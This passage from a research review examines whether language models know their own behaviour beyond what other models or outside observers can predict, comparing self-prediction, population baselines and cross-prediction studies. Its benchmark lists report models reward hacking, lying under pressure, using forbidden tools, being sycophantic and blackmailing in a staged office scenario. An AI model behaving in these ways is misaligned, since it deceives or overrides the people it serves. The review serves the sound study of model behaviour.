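| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |

All four models improved. Whether predictions are compared with new or old behavior matters most for the models whose behavior changed most. The two correlations differ by 0.20 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen, but by less than 0.01 for Gemma and DeepSeek.

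Blandfort and Pawar conclude that scoring a trained model against its old behavior overstates its self-knowledge, and that Llama's predictions partly describe how it behaved before training. Qwen's figures fit this pattern, since its predictions match its old behavior better than its new behavior. Llama's figures do not fit if the columns are labeled correctly, because its predictions match its new behavior much better. The table supports the more limited conclusion that scoring against the old behavior can either overstate or understate self-knowledge, and by a wide margin when training changes behavior a lot.

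The training also made some behavior more typical of AI models, which makes it easier to predict even if the answers stay as varied as before. Blandfort and Pawar measured this on DiscrimEval, a test of whether a model's decisions about people depend on their demographic details. They compared the improvement in each model's self-report with the improvement in a prediction made only from other models' behavior. Llama's self-report improved by 0.218 and the outside prediction by 0.126, a difference of 0.092. The difference was 0.289 for Gemma and 0.065 for Qwen.

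DeepSeek's remainder of 0.135 is harder to interpret because only 0.040 of it comes from improved self-report. The other 0.095 comes from the outside prediction getting worse, so subtracting the two changes counts the model's becoming less typical as self-knowledge.

Llama was also trained in the style of Binder and colleagues, on 30,000 questions about properties of single answers. Its self-report on DiscrimEval also improved after this training, but the remainder was essentially zero, so the whole gain came from more predictable behavior.

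The same training worked well on the task it was meant for. In the table below, accuracy is for properties of single answers in categories kept out of training. The last column is the average correlation between self-reported and measured rates on the study's benchmarks.

| Model | Constant guess | Accuracy before → after | Correlation for rates before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
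| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

These accuracies are far above the constant-guess baseline, but the study lists only one baseline per model. It should list one from before training and one from after. Llama's baseline would have had to rise 30 points to eliminate its margin over the baseline, which seems unlikely, but a smaller rise would shrink the gain.

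Training on rates did not generalize any better. DeepSeek's predictions of its own sycophancy improved from 0.06 to 0.29, while Llama's fell from 0 to −0.24. No version of the training data improved performance on every benchmark.

### Explanations that follow changed behavior

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Introspective Coupling*. They give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and ask whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. They determine the correct reply by running the model with and without the hint. Their main model is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and they build all the training labels from its behavior before training.

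They also add a penalty that discourages the model from changing its ordinary answers while it learns to explain them:

$$\text{loss}=\text{error on explanations}+\lambda\times\text{distance from original behavior}$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The penalty reduces this drift but doesn't eliminate it, and the labels describe only the old behavior, so the researchers can test whether the trained model's explanations match its old behavior or its new behavior. The explanations matched the new behavior about 88% of the time and the old behavior 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviors called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior in 79% of cases.

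The figure was 82% in a task on judging the people who wrote Reddit posts and 63% in a task on whether the model would refuse a request if the user's stated role were removed. With λ set to zero, behavior drifted much further, and the explanations instead fit the old behavior better than the new.

Guo and colleagues checked whether the new behavior was easier to predict. Each type of answer kept roughly its original share, so the model's answers had not collapsed onto one type. The model also did well both when removing the hint changed the answer and when it didn't, which it could not have done by always giving the same reply. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the new model's records. This copy explained the new model's behavior with 78.5% accuracy, which was no better than the new model did at explaining the original's behavior, so the new behavior was not easier to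 learn.

These checks don't establish the direction of influence. Explanations and ordinary answers depend on the same parameters, so learning an explanation could have changed the answer to match it more closely. The researchers' later experiments provide stronger evidence on this point because they use separate training data to change the behavior.

In one experiment, the model learned arbitrary answers to nonsense questions while it trained on explanations for real ones. Its explanations were right for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. The new questions are a reasonable test. The model nearly always follows the hint on nonsense questions, which is easy to predict, but a correct explanation must also name the answer it would give without the hint. Those answers were spread almost evenly over four letters, so a constant guess would be right at most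 about a quarter of the time. A model without the nonsense training could predict them only at chance.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a process inside the model shared by the answer and the explanation. They copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on each. Across positions in the model, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 after training with the penalty, compared with 0.53 after training without it and 0.20 in the original model. This held for the answer given with the hint, but for the answer given without it, the link was weaker and appeared in only one direction of copying.

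The conditions for the effect are not fully understood. When the researchers kept updating the labels during training so that a fixed share of them matched the model's current behavior, the effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%. This suggests that the labels must stay close to current behavior. But higher learning rates, which moved behavior further from the labels, made the effect larger. The effect also did not appear with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, unless that set was fairly large.

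### Whether the findings conflict

Blandfort and Pawar seem to disagree with Guo and colleagues about whether a trained model describes its current behavior, but the two groups tested different things.

| | Blandfort and Pawar | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A rate over many questions, or a property of one answer | The effect of removing a hint or other cue from one prompt |
| Training | LoRA | Mostly all parameters, with a penalty on drift |
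| Test of transfer | Other benchmarks and other kinds of prediction | New items in the same task, and behavior changed by other training |

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Both found that behavior changed during training and that models can learn to make better predictions about single prompts. Without the penalty, Guo and colleagues got a model that described its earlier behavior better than its current behavior, which is the outcome Blandfort and Pawar warn about. Each model in *Introspective Coupling* was trained and tested on one kind of task, so the results do not contradict the finding that gains stay narrow.

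It is still unclear whether predicted rates would also follow a change in behavior. Llama's figures suggest they might, but Qwen's suggest otherwise. Training on rates with a penalty on drift would be an informative next experiment.

### Measuring behavior again

A study that trains a model to predict itself can handle both problems by running the trained model on the test prompts again:

1. Use the new outputs as the answer key, and report accuracy against the old outputs separately.
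2. Recompute the majority-answer baseline for each type of question from the new outputs. If the analysis covers only prompts on which behavior changed, compute the baseline on those prompts, and score the same constant answers against the old behavior too.
3. Score the untrained model's saved predictions against both the old and the new outputs.

Predictions saved before training cannot have improved, so if they score higher against the trained model's outputs, the model's behavior has become easier to predict. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 45% to 62% with training, and its saved predictions score 58% against the new outputs. Then 13 of the 17 points would have appeared even if the model had learned nothing new about itself.

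## Predicting a model from what other models do

A model can beat the majority-answer baseline using only knowledge that applies to most language models. For example, most models give in to a user's pushback more often on moral disputes than on arithmetic, so a model may correctly predict the same of itself. A population baseline measures how accurate a prediction can be with only that general knowledge.

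### Four population baselines

The most direct baseline predicts a model's behavior from the average measured behavior of several other models on the same test, without asking any model about itself. If ten models abandon a correct answer in 30% of moral disputes on average, the prediction for an eleventh model is also 30%.

Another baseline averages other models' predictions of their own behavior and uses the result as a prediction about the target, the model under test.

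Researchers can also ask the target how often "capable AI agents in general" would give in, instead of how often "you" would. The model and the information it receives stay the same, so comparing the answers isolates the effect of asking the model about itself.

An outside analyst, usually another language model, can read a record of the target's results in some situations and predict its results in others. The target gets the same record and the same task. If the target has privileged access, it should be able to combine the record with what it knows about itself and predict better than the analyst.

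Blandfort and Pawar used all four baselines on twelve model entries from six labs. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning before the answer. Their nine evaluations measure:

- demographic bias in decisions about people (DiscrimEval)
- use of forbidden tools under pressure (PropensityBench)
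- accuracy on MMLU questions
- sycophancy
- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking company policy as an airline's customer-service agent
- handing the customer over to a human in the same airline role
- lying under pressure (MASK)
- agentic misalignment, such as blackmail in a staged office scenario

Each evaluation is divided into conditions, such as the academic subjects in the sycophancy test, and a method's score is the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates across those conditions. Blandfort and Pawar average this score over all usable model-evaluation pairs. They chose each method's settings on one part of the data, wrote down thirteen expected results, and then scored the methods once on the rest, the frozen test split. Nine of the expected results held exactly, one held in part, and three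 failed. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below come from the test split.

### Asking about the model and asking about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar pair each question with either a description of the situation or the exact test questions, which they show the model one at a time.

| Source of the prediction | Description only | Exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
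| Its answers about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | +0.10 | +0.35 |

When a model is given only a description of an evaluation, its answers about itself have almost no relation to its behavior. Showing it the test questions improves its predictions, whether it is asked about itself or about AI agents in general. Within each model and evaluation, the score when asking about "you" is on average 0.03 lower than when asking about AI agents in general, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. Any advantage from asking a model about itself is probably small here.

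A possible flaw in the general question is that the description of the situation still addresses the model as "you", so the model might imagine its own response and report that as typical of AI agents. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the surrounding text in the third person and tried different combinations of wording on their development data. With the exact test questions, every version scored between 0.32 and 0.38. The version that removed references to the model from both the question and the text introducing it scored highest.

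Other models' answers predict the target better than its own answers do, by 0.11 on average, but this comparison favors the other models because it averages many sets of answers. Averaging cancels some of the errors in individual answers. If $n$ models' answers each have a correlation $r$ with the target's behavior and a correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average has a correlation of

$$r_{\text{mean}}=r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

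With invented values of $n=10$, $r=0.25$ and $\rho=0.40$, the average reaches 0.37 even though no single model exceeds 0.25. So the 0.35 in the table doesn't show that a typical outside model predicts the target better than the target predicts itself. A fair comparison sets one model's answers against another's, as Blandfort and Pawar do in a separate test described below.

Giving the model its own measured history raises its score to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, scores 0.28 from the same history. Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at forecasting from a table of rates, so Blandfort and Pawar also ran a test on five evaluations in which each of the six smaller models read every model's history. The models averaged 0.24 on their own histories and 0.25 on the others', so the useful information was in the history, and being its subject gave a model no further advantage.

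The analyst's knowledge of particular models was also weak. When it received a model's name but no history, it gave similar predictions for different models, and those predictions fit the named model no better than they fit the others.

For comparison, the study also had another model write substitute scenarios from the description, and the researchers counted how often the target showed the behavior in them. This method averaged only 0.14, so asking a model for a prediction is not the only method that scores low. On agentic misalignment, however, it scored 0.56, better than any other method. That score fell to 0.27 when the writing model saw the original test prompts. The scenarios it then wrote copied the format of the originals but rarely recreated the pressure that led to the harmful choice.

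### How much a model could know about itself

Predicting a model's behavior from the mean behavior of other models scores 0.53, far above any method that involves asking a model a question. Much of what these tests measure is therefore common to many models, and self-knowledge can only improve predictions of the rest. Estimating how much is left requires the noise ceiling, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor could reach.

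To find the noise ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar take the measured rate for each condition as if it were the true rate and simulate two new measurements with the same number of samples. They correlate the two simulated sets across conditions, repeat this 300 times and average the results. This average is the reliability, and its square root is the noise ceiling.

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because both simulated sets are noisy. If each set has a correlation of $c$ with the true rates, their correlation with each other is $c^2$. A perfect predictor has no noise of its own, so its correlation with one measured set is $c$. For example, a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.90.

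This method probably sets the ceiling somewhat too high, because the measured rates contain noise and so vary more than the true rates. If half of the variance in the measured rates is noise, the reliability is 0.5, but the simulation would give about 0.67. The error is small when each rate comes from many samples.

Blandfort and Pawar drop pairs of models and evaluations if the reliability is below 0.5 or the behavior never varies, which leaves 93 of the 108 pairs. In nine of the fifteen dropped pairs, the model never showed the behavior in any condition. Most of those nine pairs involved a harmful behavior and either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

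The model-specific share is the part of a model's reliable variation that other models' behavior does not account for. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the mean of the other models, the share is

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Dividing by $c$ corrects for noise in the target's rates, and squaring turns the correlation into a share of variance. Suppose other models' mean behavior correlates at 0.60 with the target's rates, and the ceiling $c$ is 0.90. The ratio is 0.67 and its square is 0.44, so the model-specific share of the reliable variance between conditions is about 0.56.

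The next table shows eight of the evaluations, ordered by this share. The models saw the exact test questions in the two columns for the target's answers and the column for other models' answers.

| Behavior | Model-specific share | Target about itself | Target about AI in general | Other models' answers | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
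| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Sycophancy | intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Forbidden tools | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Handing over to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Breaking airline policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |

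Even perfect self-knowledge would barely show in a model's predictions of its own MMLU accuracy, because models do poorly on the same subjects. If a model's answers about itself are no more accurate there than its answers about AI in general, that is only weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. The same result on airline policy would be much stronger evidence, because about 97% of the reliable variation there is specific to the individual model.

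The airline results are less informative than that share suggests. The test split has only seven conditions for each model, and the correlation between two unrelated sets of seven numbers has a standard error of about 0.4. The model is also given only the opening of a long conversation, so it has to predict the customer's behavior as well as its own.

On both airline tests, the target's answers about itself scored 0.20 higher than its answers about AI in general. But other models' answers did about as well as the target's on the handover test and better on the policy test. This counts against self-knowledge as the explanation for the gap, although it was plausible because both tests involve a lot of model-specific behavior.

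Demographic bias is probably the best test of self-knowledge in the study, because its model-specific share is high, it has 33 conditions, the behavior is a yes-or-no decision, and the model sees everything that defines the condition. The target scores 0.26 whether the question is about itself or about AI in general, and other models' answers score 0.29. However, only seven of the twelve entries had rates reliable enough to score.

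Blandfort and Pawar say that self-prediction does not fail simply because its 0.24 is lower than the 0.53 for other models' mean behavior. They use that mean to separate shared from model-specific behavior, and say that self-prediction need not beat it. This seems right, because the mean is computed from measured results for the same conditions, and no model is given those results when it answers. They are less careful in their own illustration, where they describe other models' mean behavior, at 0.37, as beating self-prediction of Llama's sycophancy, at 0.20.

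### What a model's answers add to shared behavior

A model's answers could be less accurate than other models' behavior and still contain something that behavior lacks. A partial correlation tests for this. It measures how closely the answers follow the target's behavior after removing what each has in common with a third quantity, here the mean behavior of the other models. If $x$ is the model's answers, $y$ its behavior and $z$ the mean of the others, then

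$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the model's answers correlate at 0.40 with its behavior and at 0.50 with the mean of the other models, and its behavior correlates at 0.60 with that mean. The partial correlation between the answers and the behavior, controlling for the mean, is 0.10/0.69, or about 0.14. Most of the original 0.40 came from behavior that the models share.

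In the study, answers based only on a description have a partial correlation of 0.04, which is not distinguishable from zero. With the exact test questions, the correlation is 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This second correlation is positive in 52 of 87 model-evaluation pairs and comes mainly from demographic bias and sycophancy. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the method treats the pairs as independent even though every model faces the same conditions within an evaluation.

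Blandfort and Pawar call a positive partial correlation necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge. Without one, a model's answers add nothing to what the other models' average behavior already predicts, so they cannot reveal what is particular to that model. But the correlation can also be positive because the answers contain general information that the average happens to lack. For example, a model might predict more mistakes on a test question because the wording is confusing. If that wording would confuse many models outside the pool but didn't confuse the other models in it, the prediction improves the partial correlation without drawing on anything particular to the model.

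For a more specific test, the researchers calculate two differences for each condition. They subtract the model's answer about AI in general from its answer about itself, and other models' mean rate from the model's own rate. If the model can predict how it differs from others, the two differences should correlate across conditions.

Asking about the model itself changes its answers, notably by making them more flattering, but the changes don't correspond to the ways in which its behavior is unusual. Over four versions of the comparison on the development data, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and every interval included zero.

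The 0.12 also has little practical value for prediction. On the development data, a weighted combination of the model's own answers and other models' behavior averaged 0.56, about the same as other models' behavior alone on the same evaluations. The main exception was demographic bias, where the combination scored 0.53 and other models' behavior alone scored 0.49.

### Larger models

Self-knowledge might appear only in more capable models. Blandfort and Pawar compared larger and smaller models on demographic bias, MMLU accuracy, sycophancy and reward hacking. They left out the long agentic tests because some of the larger models never misbehaved in them. With only a description, the larger models' answers about themselves scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. With the exact test questions, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32.

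The interval around the 0.02 difference runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the data do not rule out a moderate improvement. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to show that any advantage was below 0.05, and this was one of the three expectations that failed. Across all twelve entries, higher MMLU accuracy tended to go with somewhat better self-description (correlation 0.48), but this is too few entries to distinguish the correlation from chance.

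When models predicted from the exact test questions, reasoning before answering improved the predictions of two of the three larger models. GPT-5.5 gained 0.06 when the question was about itself and 0.26 when it was about AI in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.19 and 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on both. If reasoning had given the models better access to their own tendencies, it should have helped more with the question about themselves. The larger gains on the general question suggest that reasoning helped them work out what a typical AI model would do when given a test question.

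### Whose behavior the answers fit best

Each model's answers can also serve as predictions about every other model. If the answers contain self-knowledge, they should fit the behavior of the model that gave them better than they fit any other model's. This comparison avoids the advantage of averaging because it uses one model's answers at a time.

Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. On the development data, the advantage for a model's own behavior was concentrated in forbidden tool use (0.21) and MMLU accuracy (0.17). On the test split, which used new conditions, these advantages fell to −0.11 and 0.03, so the earlier pattern was probably due to chance.

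Binder and colleagues earlier made this kind of comparison with models that had not been trained to predict themselves. Except for Llama 70B and GPT-4o, the models' predictions did not match their own behavior notably better than they matched another model's. The models often refused to answer, which may have hidden some self-knowledge, because a refusal cannot match any model's behavior.

An individual model can also show an advantage because some targets are easier to predict than others. Suppose model A's answers are so uniform that both models' predictions match A's behavior 60% of the time and model B's behavior 40% of the time. A's predictions then fit A better than B by 20 points, which looks like self-knowledge. B's predictions also fit A better by 20 points, which gives B an equal disadvantage, so the average over both models is zero. This effect could produce an advantage for two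 of the models and not for the others, so the result for Llama 70B and GPT-4o is weak evidence on its own. Comparing every model's predictions with every model's behavior, and averaging the advantage over all models, largely removes the problem.

Another of Blandfort and Pawar's experiments shows why the general question is an imperfect baseline. They showed models the exact MMLU questions and asked them to predict a named model's accuracy. On the development data, the answers had a correlation of 0.41 with the named model's behavior when a model was asked about itself by name, and 0.21 when it was asked about another model. This gap is not good evidence of self-knowledge, because the answers about other models fit the answering model's own behavior (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21).

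The likely reason is that reading a question starts the same processing the model would use to answer it, so a question that is hard for the model looks hard for every model. If this also happens when the model is asked about AI in general, its answer contains some information from its own processing. Equal scores on the two questions therefore don't prove that such information is absent. The small overall advantage of 0.02 on the test split suggests that there is little of it.

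### Reports about a model's own word probabilities

A model's answers will tend to fit the behavior of similar models well, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other. Its answers may therefore fit its own behavior best even if it has no privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes a test designed to separate self-knowledge from this similarity. The researchers studied 21 open-weight models from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them.

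Their first experiment uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For each pair, they compute two quantities:

1. The direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. It shows which sentence the model is more likely to produce.
2. The reported preference comes from asking the model a question, such as which sentence is better English, with the options labeled 1 and 2. It is the difference between the log probabilities of answering "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

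Song and colleagues then correlate the reported preferences of each model A with the direct preferences of each model B, including the case where A and B are the same. They also measure how similar A and B are by correlating their direct preferences. If a model has self-knowledge, its reported preferences should correlate with its own direct preferences more strongly than similarity alone predicts.

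The main analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model answers alike cannot be used to detect self-knowledge. Both the models' reports and their probabilities identified the grammatical sentence well above chance, so the models understood the questions. But a model's reports correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25. After accounting for similarity between models, a model's own probabilities had no advantage in predicting its reports. Relative to the model itself, other models fit about 0.05 better than expected, whether or not they came from the same family.

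This last difference may come from the statistical method, which assumes that the fit improves linearly with similarity. A model always has a similarity of 1 with itself, the top of the scale. If the fit levels off as similarity rises, the straight line predicts too high a value there, and the model seems to do worse than expected on itself. The same error could hide a small real advantage.

The strongest comparison in the study avoids this assumption. It uses versions of the open model OLMo that researchers trained on the same data in different random orders, so their direct preferences are nearly identical. Across six datasets, the difference between the fit to a model's own probabilities and the fit to the other OLMo models' probabilities ranged from −0.011 to 0.008, and none was statistically significant.

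In the second experiment, models choose which of two words better continues a text from Wikipedia, recent news, or sets of grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. Nonsense is useful because no answer is correct, so models cannot agree merely by being right. Song and colleagues again found no advantage for a model's own probabilities, including when they looked only at models with at least 70 billion parameters.

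These results apply only partly to self-prediction, because only three of the eight questions in the first experiment ask what the model itself would produce. The other five ask about English. A model can correctly call a sentence grammatical even if it would rarely write that sentence, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. The low correlations therefore show that a model's statements about grammar are a poor guide to the probabilities it assigns to words. They are weaker evidence that models cannot predict their own answers when asked to.

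Song and colleagues also point out that Binder and colleagues compared different models without controlling for how similar they were. A model could predict its own behavior better than another model can because the two learned different things in their original training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their own result is null, and that larger commercial models or other settings might produce a positive one.

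### Which models are in the pool

The results of these comparisons depend partly on which other models a study includes. Suppose a model's rates correlate at 0.60 with the mean of a varied pool, and the noise ceiling is 0.90. Its model-specific share is then 0.56. If researchers replace the pool with close relatives of the model and the correlation rises to 0.85, the share falls to 0.11, even though the model and its knowledge of itself are unchanged.

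The makeup of Blandfort and Pawar's pool could affect their results. The mean never includes another setting of the target, but the three larger models each count twice toward the mean for a smaller model, once with reasoning and once without. The mean for DeepSeek V4 Flash also includes two entries for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that the shares depend on the pool and use them mainly to rank the evaluations. MMLU accuracy and reward hacking had the lowest shares and airline policy the highest in both parts of the data. Forbidden tool use, which they expected to be among the top two, came fourth.

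The choice of models in the pool can raise or lower the partial correlation. If few of them resemble the target, the pool's mean misses some shared behavior, and the target's accurate descriptions of that behavior are counted as self-knowledge. If the pool includes close relatives of the target, the mean also captures traits found only in that family. The target might describe those traits accurately, but controlling for the mean would remove them from the measure.

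This objection doesn't apply to two of the comparisons, because neither uses the pool's behavior as a predictor. One compares asking about "you" with asking about AI agents in general, and the other has each model read its own history and other models' histories. Neither found an advantage for self-knowledge, so the choice of pool is unlikely to explain the main result. Researchers could recompute the model-specific shares and the partial correlation with one model family left out at a time, and report the range for each.

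## A second model trained on the same records

A model could beat every population baseline simply because it has seen more of its own behavior than the outsider has. Cross-prediction gives the outsider the same chance to learn. Researchers record the behavior of one model, the target, train both the target and a second model on the records, and test both on new questions about the target. Binder and colleagues rest their main claim on this comparison. Their argument has four steps:

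1. Both models learn from the same records of the target's behavior.
2. The second model is at least as good as the target at learning from such records.
3. If the target used only the records, it would therefore predict itself no better than the second model does.
4. The target does predict itself better, so it is using something that the records don't contain.

That extra something would be privileged access. The conclusion follows if the first two premises are true, but an experiment can only approximate them.

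### Llama and GPT-4o predict each other

Binder and colleagues first trained Llama 70B to predict itself. This training changed its behavior slightly, so they trained GPT-4o on records of the trained Llama's behavior. GPT-4o therefore learned from the version of Llama it had to predict, whereas Llama had learned from its own behavior before the training. If anything, this favors GPT-4o. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. The accuracies are for datasets kept out of training.

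| Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% | 12.8 |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama but predicts Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama does. Testing in both directions matters because a model that was simply better at this kind of task would predict both models more accurately. Each model's lead at predicting itself averages about 15 points, and averaging cancels any constant difference in how well the two models predict or how easy they are to predict.

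Binder and colleagues also consider whether Llama follows some simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a list, but GPT-4o should have been able to learn such a rule from the records. Before training, only GPT-4o predicted itself better than the constant guess, and only slightly, so the targets started with little advantage.

GPT-3.5 led the outside models by only 0.8 points. On new prompts from the training datasets, it scored 37.5% when predicting its own behavior, and more capable models predicted that behavior better. In the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers explained that GPT-3.5 can reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggles to extract a property from an answer it hasn't written down. So a model may have the relevant information and still predict itself no better than outside models do.

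Binder and colleagues report two different accuracies for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama and do not explain the difference. When they varied the number of training records from 1,000 to 30,000 to check that GPT-4o had seen enough, its accuracy leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. The main experiment, with about 30,000 records, gives 31.8%. Llama's score at predicting itself is 48.5% in both cases, which suggests that the target and the test questions were the same, and accuracy that has leveled off shouldn't fall by 3.4 points. The most likely cause is a separate training run. Elsewhere, they name differences between fine-tuning runs as a source of variation.

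With the higher figure, Llama's lead is still large, at 13.3 points. GPT-3.5's lead is only 0.8 points. Its p-value is 0.002, but that presumably reflects only chance in the choice of test questions. If two training runs can differ by three points, a lead this small is not evidence of a real difference.

### Whether the records are enough

The plateau is the main evidence that GPT-4o didn't just need more data. Its accuracy also leveled off when it learned to predict GPT-4, reaching 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. A commenter on the forum summary complained that the chart shows only the final value for self-prediction, so readers can't compare the two curves. One of the researchers agreed and said that earlier, unreported tests had given a similarly flat curve for self-prediction.

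More records of the same kind may not help GPT-4o, but records that also include Llama's full answers might. Each training example now gives only one property of an answer, such as the "o" in "Togo". The missing answer matters little for Llama, which can generate "Togo" again, but GPT-4o has to infer which countries Llama tends to name from single letters and similar properties.

Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection requires more than this, because it gives the outsider the target's own training data. They assume that examples of the target's behavior are roughly equivalent to that data. Adding full answers would require some care, because too much training on ordinary answers weakened self-prediction in their experiment with Claude.

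A commenter raised the more basic problem that a model is a product of its training data, so in a sense every fact about its behavior follows from that data. One of the researchers replied that the random starting values of the parameters matter too, and that the working definition depends only on whether a particular stronger model can report the fact. Privileged access is therefore relative to the observer, and one with unlimited computing power could simulate Llama exactly. The experiment shows that Llama has information GPT-4o couldn't extract from 30,000 short records in one pass of training, which is much weaker than showing that no outsider could have it.

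### Addressing the second model as "you"

The second model gets the same questions as the target, with the same pronoun, so GPT-4o is asked for the second character of "your" response and learns to answer with the second character of Llama's. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to outweigh any confusion, and their paper mentions early experiments that supported this. But when a reader asked about it, one of the researchers said they had assumed the confusion wouldn't matter and hadn't tested it. The researcher also accepted that it might be hurting the cross-trained models.

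There is some reason to expect that the second model's own tendencies will make its predictions worse. Blandfort and Pawar found that when a model predicts another model's accuracy, its answers fit its own behavior better than the other model's. Training should correct this on familiar datasets, but on a new dataset GPT-4o might predict the animal it would name next itself and answer with that animal's second letter.

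Researchers could check by counting how many of GPT-4o's wrong answers about Llama would have been right about GPT-4o. The reader proposed a control that avoids the problem: call the target "model X" in every question, even when model X is the one answering. (Other effects of wording come up in a later section.)

### Working out the answer and then its second letter

Several commenters doubted that the lead would mean much even if both premises were true. One argued that training teaches the model to skip the words "if you were asked" and treat the rest as an ordinary question, such as "What is the second letter of the next animal after fish, dog and panda?" The model works out the animal and then the letter, just as models can already name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, Llama predicts its own behavior well because the question about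 its behavior is nearly the same as the original question.

Another commenter compared this to splitting a dataset in half and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half. If the two linear models agree with each other more than with the logistic models, that does not mean that linear regression is introspective.

The researchers first replied that untrained models do badly at self-prediction, so the hypothetical can't be a mere rephrasing. The first commenter later argued that untrained models try something more complicated and confuse themselves, and that training stops them from doing so. The researchers' reply doesn't answer this version of the objection. One of them also agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter.

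Their better reply was that the identity of the president's mother follows from facts in the training data, so two capable models should both be able to work it out. The data doesn't imply which animal Llama would name, and GPT-4o couldn't predict it well even after training on Llama's records. The researchers added that a model could learn something about itself even by the two-step method, just as a person might discover their moral views by imagining a runaway trolley and noticing what they would do. A model might learn something distinctive about itself by predicting its advice on whether to charge subscription fees, though not by predicting its answer to "What is the capital of France?"

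Most of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". Llama's lead over GPT-4o suggests that, when asked a question about itself, Llama can draw on its own way of answering, which GPT-4o lacks. That ability is privileged access as defined here, even if Llama has no description of its own tendencies and doesn't distinguish "my answer" from "the answer".

Researchers could test the commenters' account in two ways. If training mostly teaches the two-step procedure, GPT-4o learns it too and applies it to the animal it would name itself. Its accuracy on Llama should then be close to the rate at which the two models' answers happen to share the property. More records of Llama would hardly raise that accuracy, which would explain the plateau. Researchers could also ask the untrained Llama the direct question about the second letter of the next animal. If its answers already matched its behavior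 about 48% of the time, self-prediction training would have taught it little except to answer the hypothetical question as if it were the direct one.

One of the researchers asked what would count as introspection, and the first commenter suggested predictions about longer outputs. For example, a model that dislikes violent films should be able to say that its review of a slasher film would be negative without writing the review. The researcher replied that another model with the same observations could learn this pattern, so the knowledge might not be privileged. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use self-prediction, because general tendencies are worth asking about, but an outsider can learn them from records. The target model has an advantage in predicting a single short answer, but one can get that answer by running the model.

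### Reversals and hints

A model's lead in predicting its own behavior disappears on some questions. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after "Are you sure?", GPT-4o scored 76.5% and Llama scored 74.5%. Binder and colleagues also found no lead in predicting how a model responds to planted opinions, such as a user's mention that a Stanford professor favors option B. The models beat the constant guess on both tasks, so the behavior was partly predictable, and for reversals, at least, the records were enough to predict it.

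The two-step account explains the first result reasonably well, since working out the answer Llama would give doesn't show whether Llama would stick to it. The second result is harder to explain, because a model could work out its answer without the professor's opinion and compare the two.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a cross-prediction test with many different causes of behavior, most of them found in real conversations. They built the test questions with an automated procedure:

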